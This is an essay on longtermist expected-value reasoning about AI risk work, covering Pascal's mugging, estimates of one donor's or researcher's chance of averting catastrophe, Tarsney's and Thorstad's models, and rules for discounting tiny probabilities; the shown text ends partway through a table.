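# Tiny Individual Impact and the Longtermist Case for AI Risk Work

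## The chance of an AI catastrophe and the chance of preventing it

Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their acts may affect the very far future. Longtermists often concentrate on existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and many of them think advanced AI could cause one. They usually argue from expected value, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Petra Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, takes an example from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Suppose 10^14 people are still to come, which is one of their more conservative figures. An act that lowers the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, then saves 10^14 × 10^-8 = 1 million lives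 in expectation, although it will almost certainly make no difference.

The same arithmetic goes wrong in a case known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger tells Pascal that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and will use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion extra happy days in return for ten livres. Pascal is nearly sure the man is lying, but the reward is so large that paying has the higher expected value. If Pascal hesitates, the stranger can always name a larger reward. Kosonen also retells a version with humanity at stake. A man in a pub tells Pascal that a deadly disease is coming and that the brewery developing the vaccine needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal can save the world by buying him a pint of the brewery's ale.

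Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on value has to accept fanaticism, the view that any chance of a good outcome, however small, is better than a sure good if the outcome is good enough. One way to avoid this is probability discounting, which treats probabilities below some threshold as zero when deciding. It is unrelated to discounting future benefits over time. The idea goes back to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, and its defenders have proposed thresholds from 1 in 10,000 down to about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

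The case for AI risk work can run into this problem through two small probabilities that people often confuse. One is the chance that a particular donation or career prevents the catastrophe. The other is the chance that the future will hold the astronomical populations that make the expected values so large. A high risk of extinction leaves more risk for a donor to reduce, but it also makes a vast future less likely.

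### Baseline risk and difference-making probability

Baseline risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens if the agent does nothing. For AI, people often call it p(doom). The difference-making probability of an act is the amount by which the act lowers that risk:

p = Pr(safe if I act) − Pr(safe if I do not)

The baseline risk is an upper limit on p, since nobody can remove more risk than there is, but it doesn't set a lower limit. If the baseline risk is 50%, p could be 50%, one in a trillion, or zero.

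In April 2026, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that a common defence of AI safety work relies on the wrong probability. The defence is that the work can't be a Pascal's mugging because p(doom) is high. On this view, 10% and even 1% are ordinary probabilities of the sort people act on every week, and preparing for a disaster that will probably not happen is plain foresight.

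In Thornley's example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is a 1 in a bajillion chance that he is telling the truth, and he points out that the coin will settle the fate of 10 bajillion people. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, because the outcome he offers to avert has a probability of 50%.

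Nobody should find that persuasive. The coin would land heads half the time anyway, so p is half of 1 in a bajillion, and the 50% baseline risk does not raise it. Expected value still favours paying, with an expected five people moved from hell to heaven for one wallet, which is what makes the case a mugging. Anyone who wants to show that AI safety work is not a mugging has to defend a claim about p.

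One reader replied that Thornley had misjudged the purpose of the slogan "p(doom) is high." According to this reader, people who use it are mostly talking about what governments or the world should do, and are answering critics who think the whole subject rests on a remote possibility. They assume that society could greatly reduce the risk if it tried. Thornley accepted much of this. The slogan needs a further premise whether it is applied to the world or to an individual. Thornley thought it safe enough to leave unsaid "if the risk is high, the world can probably avert it," but not "if the risk is high, you can probably avert it."

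Serious work supports the public reading. The advocacy document *The Problem* maintains that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones estimates what such a response might be worth. US policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per head, which Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) puts at around $86,000. Spread over two decades, it could justify spending 5% of GDP every year. Jones's rough calculation counts only people now alive, so it doesn't depend on longtermism or an enormous payoff. As Jones says, though, the spending has to work. A programme that removed only a tenth of the risk would be worth only a tenth as much, so society, too, has to estimate the probability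 that its efforts will make a difference.

Thornley thinks one person's chance of preventing an AI catastrophe is "high, or at least high enough", because the outcome is still open and most readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, whom they can influence through a chain of contacts. This puts their chance well above 1 in a bajillion, but it is a weak guide to the actual number. If each of four links has a 1 in 10 chance of passing the influence on, the probability that it reaches the end of the chain is 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 100 per link, the probability is 1 in 100 million. In either case, the person at the end must still be in a position to change the outcome.

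### Estimates of one person's chance

A rough calculation from about a decade ago, meant as an illustration, multiplied three estimates: a 10% chance that humanity creates a superintelligence within a century, a 30% chance that harder and earlier work can solve the safety problem, and a 1% contribution toward that by a team of five people who started then and continued through their careers. The result is 0.03% for the team, or 0.006% for each member, which is 60 in a million.

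The 1% looked reasonable at the time because five people would have been a 20% increase in the world's effort, which implies a field of about 25. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, uses a September 2025 count of about 1,100 people, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. If each doubling of the field brings the same improvement, adding five people to 1,100 achieves about a fortieth of what adding five to 25 did. The share per person drops from 60 in a million to about 1.5 in a million. The 10% chance of superintelligence now looks far too low, but raising it to 100% would increase the share only tenfold, which is not enough to offset the fortyfold drop.

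Another figure that comes up in these arguments is 50 in a million per person, or less. A simple model behind it supposes that a safety workforce of 100,000 would take 20 percentage points off the risk, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce. With 350 people already at work, one more contributes

0.20 × ln(351/350) ÷ ln(100,000) ≈ 0.00005,

or about 50 in a million. With 1,100 already at work, the same formula gives 16 in a million.

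Average and marginal impact also differ in this model, because the most useful work already has someone doing it. The first 350 people remove about 10 percentage points of risk, an average of some 290 in a million each, while the 351st removes 50 in a million. A person deciding whether to join needs the marginal figure, since the average would overstate their chance of preventing a catastrophe almost sixfold. The average also misleads if a few people have most of the impact. When the modeller assumed instead that a tenth of the workforce accounts for nine-tenths of the impact, the mean was 286 in a million and the median was 31.

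Estimates for donors usually start from Greaves and MacAskill's figures, which Kosonen uses. Greaves and MacAskill put the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next century at a deliberately low 0.1%, and suppose that $1 billion of safety spending would reduce that risk by a hundredth. That spending would therefore lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. Proportionally, a $1 million gift would lower it by 1 in 100 million, and a $10,000 gift by 1 in 10 billion.

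Most of those inputs have since changed. Hazem collects several estimates of the baseline risk. In a forecasting tournament whose results were published in 2023, superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting real events) gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and experts in the field gave 3%. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was about 9%. The forecasting group Samotsvety estimated 25% in 2022. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested 10% within 20 years as a figure for governments and on another occasion more than 50%, according to *The Problem*. These estimates cover somewhat different events and periods, and none is based on a track record of similar catastrophes.

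Spending on AI safety has grown quickly. The entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting. Their sum, about $2.4 billion, is used here as a low figure for total spending so far because it leaves out earlier years and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

To estimate how much the work helps, Hazem assumes that each doubling of cumulative effort cuts the risk by 5% of its current level, and admits that nobody has measured this. With a baseline risk of 5%, one doubling then removes 5% × 5% = 0.25 percentage points and costs $2.4 billion. That equals 240,000 gifts of $10,000, so each gift lowers the risk by 0.0025 ÷ 240,000, or about 1 in 96 million. A gift of $1 million lowers it by about 1 in 960,000. Both reductions are roughly a hundred times as large as in the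 older estimate, and nearly all of the change comes from raising the baseline risk from 0.1% to 5%.

Hazem's own model considers a student who starts a safety career in 2029, 3.6 years before human-level AI arrives. Because juniors are counted as less productive, the student contributes 1.7 researcher-years to a field total of 15,000. Hazem then counts only 30% of that contribution, since someone else might have done the job nearly as well. With these inputs, the student would reduce the risk by about 2.5 millionths of its original level. Hazem first multiplied this by a baseline risk of 0.75%, credited to Samotsvety, until a member of the group pointed out that its figure was 25%. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The table recomputes both cases for four baseline risks.

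| Baseline risk | $10,000 gift | $1 million gift | One short early career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 1 in 1.3 billion | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 110 million |
| 3% (tournament experts) | 1 in 160 million | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 14 million |
| 5% (AI researchers, median) | 1 in 96 million | 1 in 960,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| 25% (Samotsvety) | 1 in 19 million | 1 in 190,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |

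At a 5% risk, the career figure is about 130 times lower than the 16 in a million from the logarithmic model. The gap comes mostly from assumptions other than p(doom). In the logarithmic model, each doubling of the field reduces risk by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with Hazem's 0.25. The career figure also assumes a short junior career and a replacement who would otherwise do the job, while the logarithmic model assumes neither. Anyone who rejects those two assumptions, such as a senior researcher with an unusual skill, should expect a much higher number than the table gives.

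The gift figures are averages over a whole doubling of spending, but returns diminish within that doubling. On Hazem's assumption, the first dollar of the $2.4 billion does about 1.5 times as much as the average dollar, and the last about 0.7 times as much. Much more money may be coming. TNW reported a projection of about $37 billion a year in new giving, to causes of every kind, from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's founders and staff. If one year of that giving all went to AI safety, total spending would double four times, the risk would fall from 5% to about 4.1%, and the next $10,000 would reduce the risk by roughly a twentieth as much as it does today.

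So a typical donor's p is between one in tens of millions and one in billions, and a safety worker's might be anywhere from one in a hundred million to one in tens of thousands. But for a donor who gives $1 billion, p is about 1 in 1,000, given the inputs above and a 5% risk.

People who accept one of the smaller figures can still disagree about whether to call it "Pascalian." One commentator accepted 50 in a million but thought those odds too low to stake a whole career on, and would not devote a lifetime to a religion at the same odds even for infinite bliss. Another replied that 50 in a million is 1 in 20,000, and that nobody calls entering a lottery at those odds a Pascal's mugging if the prize is big enough to make the ticket a good buy.

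Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, puts the chance that an engine failure leads to a fatal crash at no more than 1 in a million flights. One pilot's extra training or pre-flight briefing averts only a small part of that risk, yet most people admire pilots who practise for emergencies they will probably never meet. This shows that a tiny p is not enough to make an act absurd. The comparison is less help in estimating the probabilities for AI, because aviation has millions of flights a year to learn from, while the 5% per doubling in the AI case is a guess.

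### Safety work that raises the risk

Safety work can also do harm, although the discussion so far has assumed that it either helps or does nothing. The value p already accounts for harm because it equals the chance that an act turns a catastrophe into a safe outcome, minus the chance that it turns a safe outcome into a catastrophe. If the second chance is larger, p is negative.

Several writers have discussed the worry that AI safety work could do harm. Jordan Taylor's *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* (2022) quotes a speaker discussing the claim that early warnings about AI helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI and sped up progress in general. Michael Dickens, commenting on Hazem's post, argued that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to turn into products. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the problem, wrote there that all of the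 difficulty is in making sure the work helps rather than harms, and that even worthless research does damage because it takes up attention. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne state the worry more generally in *AI Safety*: if AI systems will fail sooner or later, and safety measures let them grow more powerful before they do, the measures make the eventual failure worse.

How much the possibility of making things worse matters depends on how likely it is. In reply to Dickens, Hazem suggested a 90% chance that each doubling of the field cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected cut is then 8%, which barely changes the estimates above. Harm is a larger concern under the default settings of a model by the research group Rethink Priorities, as another commenter reported them. A small project on AI misalignment has a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if it does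 have an effect, a 70% chance that the effect is good. It therefore has about a 2.5% chance of doing good and a 1.1% chance of doing harm. If the good and bad effects are equally large, the expected harm cancels more than two-fifths of the expected benefit. If they were also equally likely, the net expected benefit would be zero, however much influence the project had.

In the alley and pub examples, the most a person can lose is a wallet or the price of a pint, but a safety researcher who is wrong about whether their work raises or lowers the risk may help cause the catastrophe. Dickens suggested that people settle that question before adjusting any inputs, and that nobody start a career in AI safety without a theory of why such work did harm in the past and a plan for avoiding similar harm.

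## Tarsney's model: when a tiny chance outweighs a sure benefit

Multiplying a tiny p by everyone who might ever live assumes that a catastrophe prevented now stays prevented. But humanity could survive AI and die out from some other cause two centuries later, and then most of those future people would never exist. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney built two models to find out how much this matters. More is at stake further into the future, but the effects of present actions are harder to predict, so Tarsney asks whether the stakes grow faster than our predictable influence fades.

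Tarsney grants longtermists the theoretical assumptions they usually want: people have precise probabilities, the value of an outcome is the total welfare in it, and the right act is the one with the highest expected value. But on most factual questions, he picks numbers that count against them.

### The $1 million choice

In Tarsney's model, a philanthropist can spend $1 million either on public health in poor countries or on reducing existential risk. His example of risk reduction is pandemic research, not AI work. He assumes that public health programmes save a life for about $3,000 and that each life saved is worth 30 healthy life-years. The health grant then buys 10,000 healthy life-years, which he sets as 1 unit of value. The risk grant is better if its expected value is more than 1 unit, counting only benefits after the year 3022, when he takes the far future to begin.

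To estimate p, he first works out how much of humanity's labour $1 million can buy. Five billion people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year put in 10^13 hours a year, or 10^16 hours over the next 1,000 years. The grant pays ten people for a year, which is 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total. Tarsney then assumes that if humanity spent all of that labour on surviving the 1,000 years, its chance of survival would rise by one percentage point. The grant's proportional share is

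p = (2 × 10^-12) × 0.01 = 2 × 10^-14,

or 1 in 50 trillion. He thinks this is much too low. The first money spent on a neglected problem usually does more than the average, and money spent now can help against dangers that money spent in 500 years will be too late for. Other estimates that he cites imply anything from 6 × 10^-14 to 10^-7 for the same $1 million, a range of more than a millionfold.

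### Nullifying events

If the grant does save humanity, it keeps making a difference until what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event. Some of these events are bad, such as a later war or plague that destroys the civilisation the grant saved. Others are good. If humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere, and the universe would then have had a civilisation even without the grant. Tarsney writes r for the expected number of such events per year and keeps it constant after 3022.

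In his steady-state model, humanity never leaves the solar system:

EV = p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt ≈ p × v / r

Here v is the value of one year of civilisation on Earth. Tarsney sets it at 6 billion healthy life-years, or 600,000 units, which is roughly today's level. The term e^(−rt) is the probability that no nullifying event has happened t years after 3022. The integral stops at 500 million years, when a hotter Sun could make Earth uninhabitable. Unless r is extremely low, the integral is about 1/r, the average wait for the first nullifying event. If that wait is 10,000 years, a successful grant secures 6 billion units. Multiplying this by p gives 0.00012 units, far less than the health grant provides.

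The cubic growth model adds space settlement:

EV = p × ∫ [v + w × n(st)] e^(−rt) dt

In Tarsney's model, settlers leave Earth in all directions in 3022 at an average speed s, set at a tenth of the speed of light. After t years they have reached every star within a distance st, and n(st) is the number of those stars. Each star adds a value of w per year, set at 30,000 units by assuming that an average star supports 300 million people. The number of stars reached grows with the cube of time, but more slowly once the settlers leave the Milky Way and stars become sparse.

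Exponential decay eventually overtakes cubic growth, so the total is finite, but it depends heavily on r. If r falls by a factor of ten, civilisation lasts about ten times as long and reaches about a thousand times as many stars, which makes the grant worth up to 10,000 times as much. Without settlement, the grant would be worth only ten times as much. In the table of Tarsney's results, a figure above 1 means the risk grant is worth more than the public health spending.

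| Nullifying events per year (r) | Earth only | With space settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.001 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.000001 | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 0.00000001 | 1.2 | 450 billion |

With settlement, the two grants break even when r is about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years. Tarsney thinks that rate is towards the high end of what is plausible, so the risk grant has a fair chance of being the better choice. If humanity stays on Earth, the grants break even at about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. This is a very demanding standard, since another intelligent species might well evolve on Earth sooner than that.

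Schwitzgebel, in the recent paper *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, denies that anyone can justifiably expect to have more than a negligible good influence a billion or more years from now. Even if he is right, Tarsney's risk grant could still beat public health, because its effects don't need to last that long. If r is 0.00001 and humanity settles space, 99% of the value arrives within about a million years.

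### Uncertainty and fanaticism

The table treats r and the other inputs as known, and Tarsney thinks this is its main fault. Nobody knows r to within many orders of magnitude, and an expected value has to average over the possibilities. The favourable ones are worth so much that they dominate the average even if they are improbable. He therefore proposes minimum probabilities that he thinks a reasonable person should accept, given that humanity survives to 3022:

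- 1 in 1,000 that humanity settles space
- 1 in 1,000 that r is then no more than 0.000001
- 1 in 100 that the settlers travel at 0.8 times the speed of light or faster
- 1 in a million that they build Dyson spheres, structures that capture a star's whole energy output, and use them to run 10^25 happy simulated lives per star

Settlement and a low r together have a probability of 1 in a million. The grant is worth 47 million units if both hold, so they contribute 47 units to its expected value, which is enough to beat public health. Assuming Dyson spheres as well lowers the joint probability to 1 in a trillion but raises the payoff by a much larger factor, so the expected value becomes at least 1.6 × 10^11 units. Assuming faster ships hardly changes the total.

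One reviewer of the paper thought that the probability of Dyson spheres or such fast ships might be as low as 10^-1000. Tarsney calls that overconfident, but concedes that the choice is partly subjective. A vast future could also be bad. Tarsney assumes that futures below the Dyson-sphere level are, on average, at least no worse than an empty universe. In a 2022 critique of an earlier draft, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry pointed out that settlers could take factory farming with them or run simulated minds that suffer. If a bad future on the scale of Dyson spheres were as likely as a good one, the two would cancel and the 1.6 × 10^11 units would disappear. The critics thought that the good futures probably outweigh the bad and that Tarsney's conclusion holds, but wanted an argument for it.

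Even with that granted, the result depends on extremely small probabilities. The Dyson-sphere payoff requires the grant to save humanity, which has a probability of 2 × 10^-14, and the future to turn out in a way that has a probability of 1 in a trillion. The chance of both is 2 × 10^-26. A philanthropist who gives up 10,000 healthy life-years for that chance is in much the same position as Pascal handing over his ten livres.

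Tarsney suggests a way to measure how "Pascalian" such a choice is. He lists each option's possible payoffs from worst to best, cuts the same amount of probability, μ, from both ends, and finds the smallest cut, μ*, that changes which option has the highest expected value. The score is 1 − 2μ*, so a choice that changes after a tiny cut scores almost 1. He means this only as a rough heuristic, since two ordinary options that are nearly tied would also score close to 1.

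For the $1 million choice, Tarsney's illustrative values of μ* range from 10^-18 or less to 10^-8 or more. The low end is for someone who accepts his pessimistic p and thinks the favourable assumptions about the future are also improbable. The high end, a chance of about 1 in 100 million, is for someone who puts p at about 10^-7 and considers space settlement, fast ships, very low r and enormous value per star each more likely than not.

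Tarsney concludes that the challenge is serious but "not fatal to the longtermist thesis". People who maximise expected value can remain longtermists under almost any plausible inputs. Those who distrust tiny probabilities need the facts to be more favourable. Tarsney has a separate theory, based on stochastic dominance, of when people may ignore such probabilities, and cases like this one are borderline under it.

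### The model with an AI estimate

Tarsney did not apply his model to AI, but doing so takes only a new value of p. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 million of AI safety spending lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10^-8, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's p. The steady-state model then gives

EV ≈ 10^-8 × 600,000 / r = 0.006 / r.

The AI grant beats public health if r is below about 0.006 a year, which corresponds to a 45% chance of a nullifying event each century. If r is 0.0001, the grant is worth 60 units. (Tarsney also gets 0.006, but with a p of 10^-10 and an Earth with a hundred times today's value.) So the case for the grant doesn't depend on space settlement or simulated minds, though it still depends on a 1 in 100 million chance that the money makes any difference.

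This calculation overstates the far-future benefits, though, because Tarsney's p is the change in the probability of surviving until 3022, while the AI estimate covers only the next century. Friedman and colleagues made a related criticism, that the model starts counting nullifying events only after 1,000 years. If such events also happen at rate r between now and 3022, then at 0.006 a year, a world saved from AI has only about a 1 in 400 chance of reaching 3022 without one. If only the benefits after 3022 count, the break-even rate falls to about 0.0014 a year, or 13% a century. Counting the earlier benefits as well raises the break-even rate back to 0.006, but at that rate nearly all the benefits go to people living in the next few centuries.

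The AI grant can also be compared with public health by counting only people already alive. Seven billion people with an average of 40 healthy years left have 280 billion life-years, or 28 million units. If p is 10^-8, protecting them is worth 0.28 units, so public health is worth more unless future people count. But the estimate that used a 5% baseline risk put p at about 1 in 960,000 for a $1 million gift. At that probability, the protection is worth 29 units, so the grant is worth more even if future people don't count.

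### High continuing risk and the time of perils

If the danger continues century after century, a high risk also shortens the future that a donor is trying to save. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this effect undoes much of the longtermist case. In his simplest model, every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction (now per century, not per year). The expected value of the future after this century is only 4v if r is 20%, but nearly 1,000v if r is 0.1%.

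Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. The risk falls by f × r, and surviving the century is worth v / r, so the cut is worth f × v, whatever r is. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk was 2% or 20%. If the act instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, as a $1 million grant with a known p does, its value is p × v / r, as in the steady-state formula. A risk 100 times higher then makes the act worth a hundredth as much.

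Growth in the value of each century raises all of these numbers, but it also means that a pessimistic estimate of the risk lowers them by a larger factor. With cubic growth starting now, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth about 60 times the value of the present century, while removing a tenth of a 0.2% risk is worth 75 million times that value.

With a p of 10^-8 and a 20% risk every century, the AI grant yields 3 units on an Earth with today's population. That is still more good than public health does, but only about 0.3 of those units arrive more than 1,000 years from now. A donor who accepts these numbers has a reason to give to AI safety, but not a longtermist one.

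Thorstad thinks the best reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. He compares humanity's situation to that of a person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend. If a long life will follow, the person should do a great deal to survive until Monday. If the same daily risk lasted all year, the person would almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left. In Thorstad's model, removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk is worth 160 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.01% a century. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, it is worth a tenth of a century.

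Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but he doesn't see how a few colonies on Mars could stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth. He leaves aside the possibility that AI ends the time of perils by managing every other risk, because the question is too large for his paper. That possibility matters most for AI safety. Friedman and colleagues expect a civilisation with aligned superintelligence to face fewer extinction events, which in Tarsney's model means a lower r. Thornley notes in a summary of the paper that the time of perils hypothesis is also compatible with Tarsney's constant r, because that rate applies only after 3022.

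In May 2025, Mathers asked in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* whether leading longtermists had answered these arguments. One commenter knew of no major published reply since Thorstad's work appeared. Another thought the few philosophers who could have written one had moved on to questions about AI. A third named Tarsney's paper as the standard response because it allows for uncertainty about r, although the paper is older than the blog posts Mathers had in mind.

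A commenter in the same discussion thought it was odd to rely on aligned AI to end the time of perils when many people who work on AI risk are pessimistic about alignment. But they can consistently believe that alignment is unlikely to succeed and that success would bring lasting safety. If this century is the only dangerous one, Thorstad's own formula implies that reducing the risk by a given fraction is worth more when the risk is higher, so pessimism strengthens the case for acting. With a later risk of 0.01% a century, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth about 200 centuries, and removing a tenth of a 50% risk is worth about 500. The argument is weaker where it assumes that surviving AI leads to lasting safety. Vasco Grilo objected there that it is easier to postpone extinction from 2025 to 2026 than to postpone it until humanity has spread across the universe, and that he knew of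 no model of how reducing near-term risk leads to permanent safety.

Thorstad described his strategy as "shedding zeros" in a podcast interview that another participant quoted to Mathers. When he raises an objection, longtermists tend to reply that their case would survive losing eight or nine orders of magnitude. He thinks it can survive each loss separately but not all of them together. Tarsney's total of 1.6 × 10^11 units already includes deductions for doubts about settlement, r and Dyson spheres. It could shrink by another eleven factors of ten and still beat public health, but it depends on a 2 × 10^-26 chance. The Earth-only AI case needs a far less extreme probability but has a much smaller margin. At an r of 0.0001 the grant is worth 60 units, and losing two more zeros would put it below public health.

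## Rules for ignoring small probabilities and what each says about AI work

A donor who treats a 1 in 100 million chance as zero can refuse to fund AI safety, however much good the money would do in expectation. Whether that makes sense depends on the threshold below which people may ignore a probability, and on which probability they should compare with it.

Most proposed thresholds come from everyday life. Kosonen reviews three in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, a chapter of the 2022 thesis. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man dies on a given day, which reasonable people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying in the next 24 hours and a 37-year-old's, which he thought nobody would worry about. The philosopher Bradley Monton uses about 1 in 2 quadrillion,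 based on the chance of tossing about 50 tails in a row, which he treats as zero.

The table compares these thresholds with the estimates for a 5% baseline risk. The last column compares them with the logarithmic model's estimate of 16 in a million.

| Threshold | $10,000 gift (1 in 96 million) | Short early career (1 in 8 million) | Career, logarithmic model (1 in 62,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | Too small | Too small | Too small |
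| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | Too small | Too small | Counts |
| Monton: 1 in 2 quadrillion | Counts | Counts | Counts |

With Monton's threshold, even a gift of a twentieth of a cent to AI safety counts. A $10,000 gift to asteroid detection does not, since Kosonen estimates that it lowers the risk of extinction by only 1 in 33,000 trillion. Monton lets individuals choose their own thresholds, though he would call a threshold of one half irrational and an astronomically small one unreasonable. So two people can agree on every fact about AI, disagree about whether to work on it, and both be reasonable by his standards.

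### Ignoring improbable outcomes

Under the simplest rule, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, a person drops every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities until they add to one, and picks the option with the highest expected value.

This rule suggests what Kosonen calls the Low Risks Argument, that existential catastrophes are so improbable that people should plan as though none will happen. The argument is somewhat plausible for asteroids, which have about a 1 in 15 billion chance of causing extinction in the next century. But it fails for AI on the usual estimates, since even Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately low estimate of 0.1% is ten times Buffon's threshold, the highest of the three.

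Naive discounting has a deeper problem, because people can divide outcomes as finely as they like. "Extinction from AI this century" is one outcome, and so is "extinction from AI between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055." A 5% risk spread evenly over a century comes to about 1 in 18 million per hour. Someone with Condorcet's threshold could ignore each hour in turn, and so ignore the whole 5%. Grouping outcomes by their value doesn't help, since extinction a day later has a slightly different value. Kosonen sees no privileged way to divide outcomes, but thinks a solution is acceptable only if it doesn't require people to ignore a 1 in 10 risk of an AI catastrophe.

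Naive discounting also violates dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is never worse and sometimes better. For example, it ranks a tiny chance of saving a life as no better than no chance, even when taking the chance has no downside. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties fixes this case but not some more complicated ones.

### Trimming the best and worst outcomes

Tail discounting avoids the problem of dividing outcomes. The person ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, cuts a slice of probability from each end, and takes the expected value of what remains. If two options tie, the person compares their full expected values. Describing extinction hour by hour barely changes the order of the outcomes, so it makes no real difference to what the person cuts.

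Kosonen argues that near-term extinction will usually fall in the middle when outcomes are ranked from worst to best. Some possible futures contain so much suffering that they are worse than extinction, others are better, and both kinds are probable enough that extinction still counts even if its own probability is far below the threshold. So the Low Risks Argument would fail under tail discounting even if AI were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

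The cut at the top might do more damage. According to the Small Future Argument, once people ignore space settlement and digital minds as improbable best cases, too few future people remain for longtermism to be true. Kosonen tests this with a donor called Shivani, who has $10,000 and could save 2.5 lives by paying for malaria nets. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, her p for AI safety is 1 in 10 billion. AI safety therefore saves more lives in the far future than the nets save now if the expected number of people living more than a century from now is above

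2.5 ÷ 10^-10 = 25 billion.

With a steady population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years, that takes 182 years. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, humanity must have an expected lifespan of at least 265 years from today, which means a yearly risk of no more than 0.38%. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the next century is equivalent to about 0.18% a year, so it passes. The test is much harder for other causes to pass. Pandemic prevention requires 125 trillion future people and an expected lifespan of about 900,000 years, and asteroid detection requires an expected lifespan of 600 million years.

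Ignoring the longest futures hardly changes the AI result. At a risk of 0.38% a year, all but about one of the 265 expected years fall within the next 2,000. The newer estimate of p, 1 in 96 million, lowers the required number of future people to 240 million, fewer than would die in two years at Kosonen's population. It also makes the result less sensitive to pessimism about humanity's survival. If humanity had only an even chance of surviving each century, the expected number of people after the next hundred years would be about 10 billion. Shivani's gift would then save, in expectation, about one of them at the older p and about 100 at the newer one.

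The Small Future Argument matters mainly to people whose case for AI risk work depends on an enormous future. At the minimum probabilities Tarsney suggested for space settlement and Dyson spheres, ignoring probabilities below Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold could exclude both scenarios. Monton's threshold is low enough that both would still count.

### Ignoring the state in which the act matters

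The No Difference Argument is directly about p, a person's chance of making a difference to whether a catastrophe happens. It holds that p is so small that the person should ignore it. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls this the strongest of the three arguments.

State discounting is the rule that fits it. A state is a way the world might be, leaving aside what the person chooses, and the rule drops states whose probability is below the threshold. For Shivani's $10,000, Kosonen divides the possibilities as follows:

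| | Catastrophe whatever she does (about 0.001) | Her gift decides (10^-10) | Safe whatever she does (about 0.999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donate to AI safety | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Do nothing | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

If Shivani's threshold is above 1 in 10 billion, she drops the middle column. Her two options then have the same results, and malaria nets are better than either because they certainly save lives.

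But states are as easy to divide as outcomes. The table works because it puts every way the gift could prevent a catastrophe into one column, and Kosonen thinks this choice is arbitrary. Shivani could instead split that column into many, according to how much value was at stake. Each column's probability could then be small enough to ignore, so someone with a high total chance of preventing a catastrophe could end up ignoring all of it.

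Dividing states by value also violates dominance. In Kosonen's example, humanity has a billion years left on Earth and the threshold is just above 2%. Space programme A has a 3% chance of extending humanity's lifespan to two billion years and a 2% chance of extending it to five billion. For programme B, the chances are 4% and 1%. The programmes have the same result except in one event with a probability of 1%, when A yields five billion years and B yields two billion, so A is clearly better. But a state discounter who compares each programme with doing nothing drops the five-billion-year state both times, because its probability is below the threshold. That leaves an expected lifespan of 1.03 billion years for A and 1.04 billion for B, so the discounter chooses B.

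Comparing options directly with each other leads to a different problem. Suppose the threshold is 2%, and Shivani has these options:

| Option | Remaining AI risk | Lives saved now |
|---|---|---|
| Pure AI safety | 3% | 0 |
| Mixed AI safety | 4% | 1 |
| Malaria nets | 5% | 2 |

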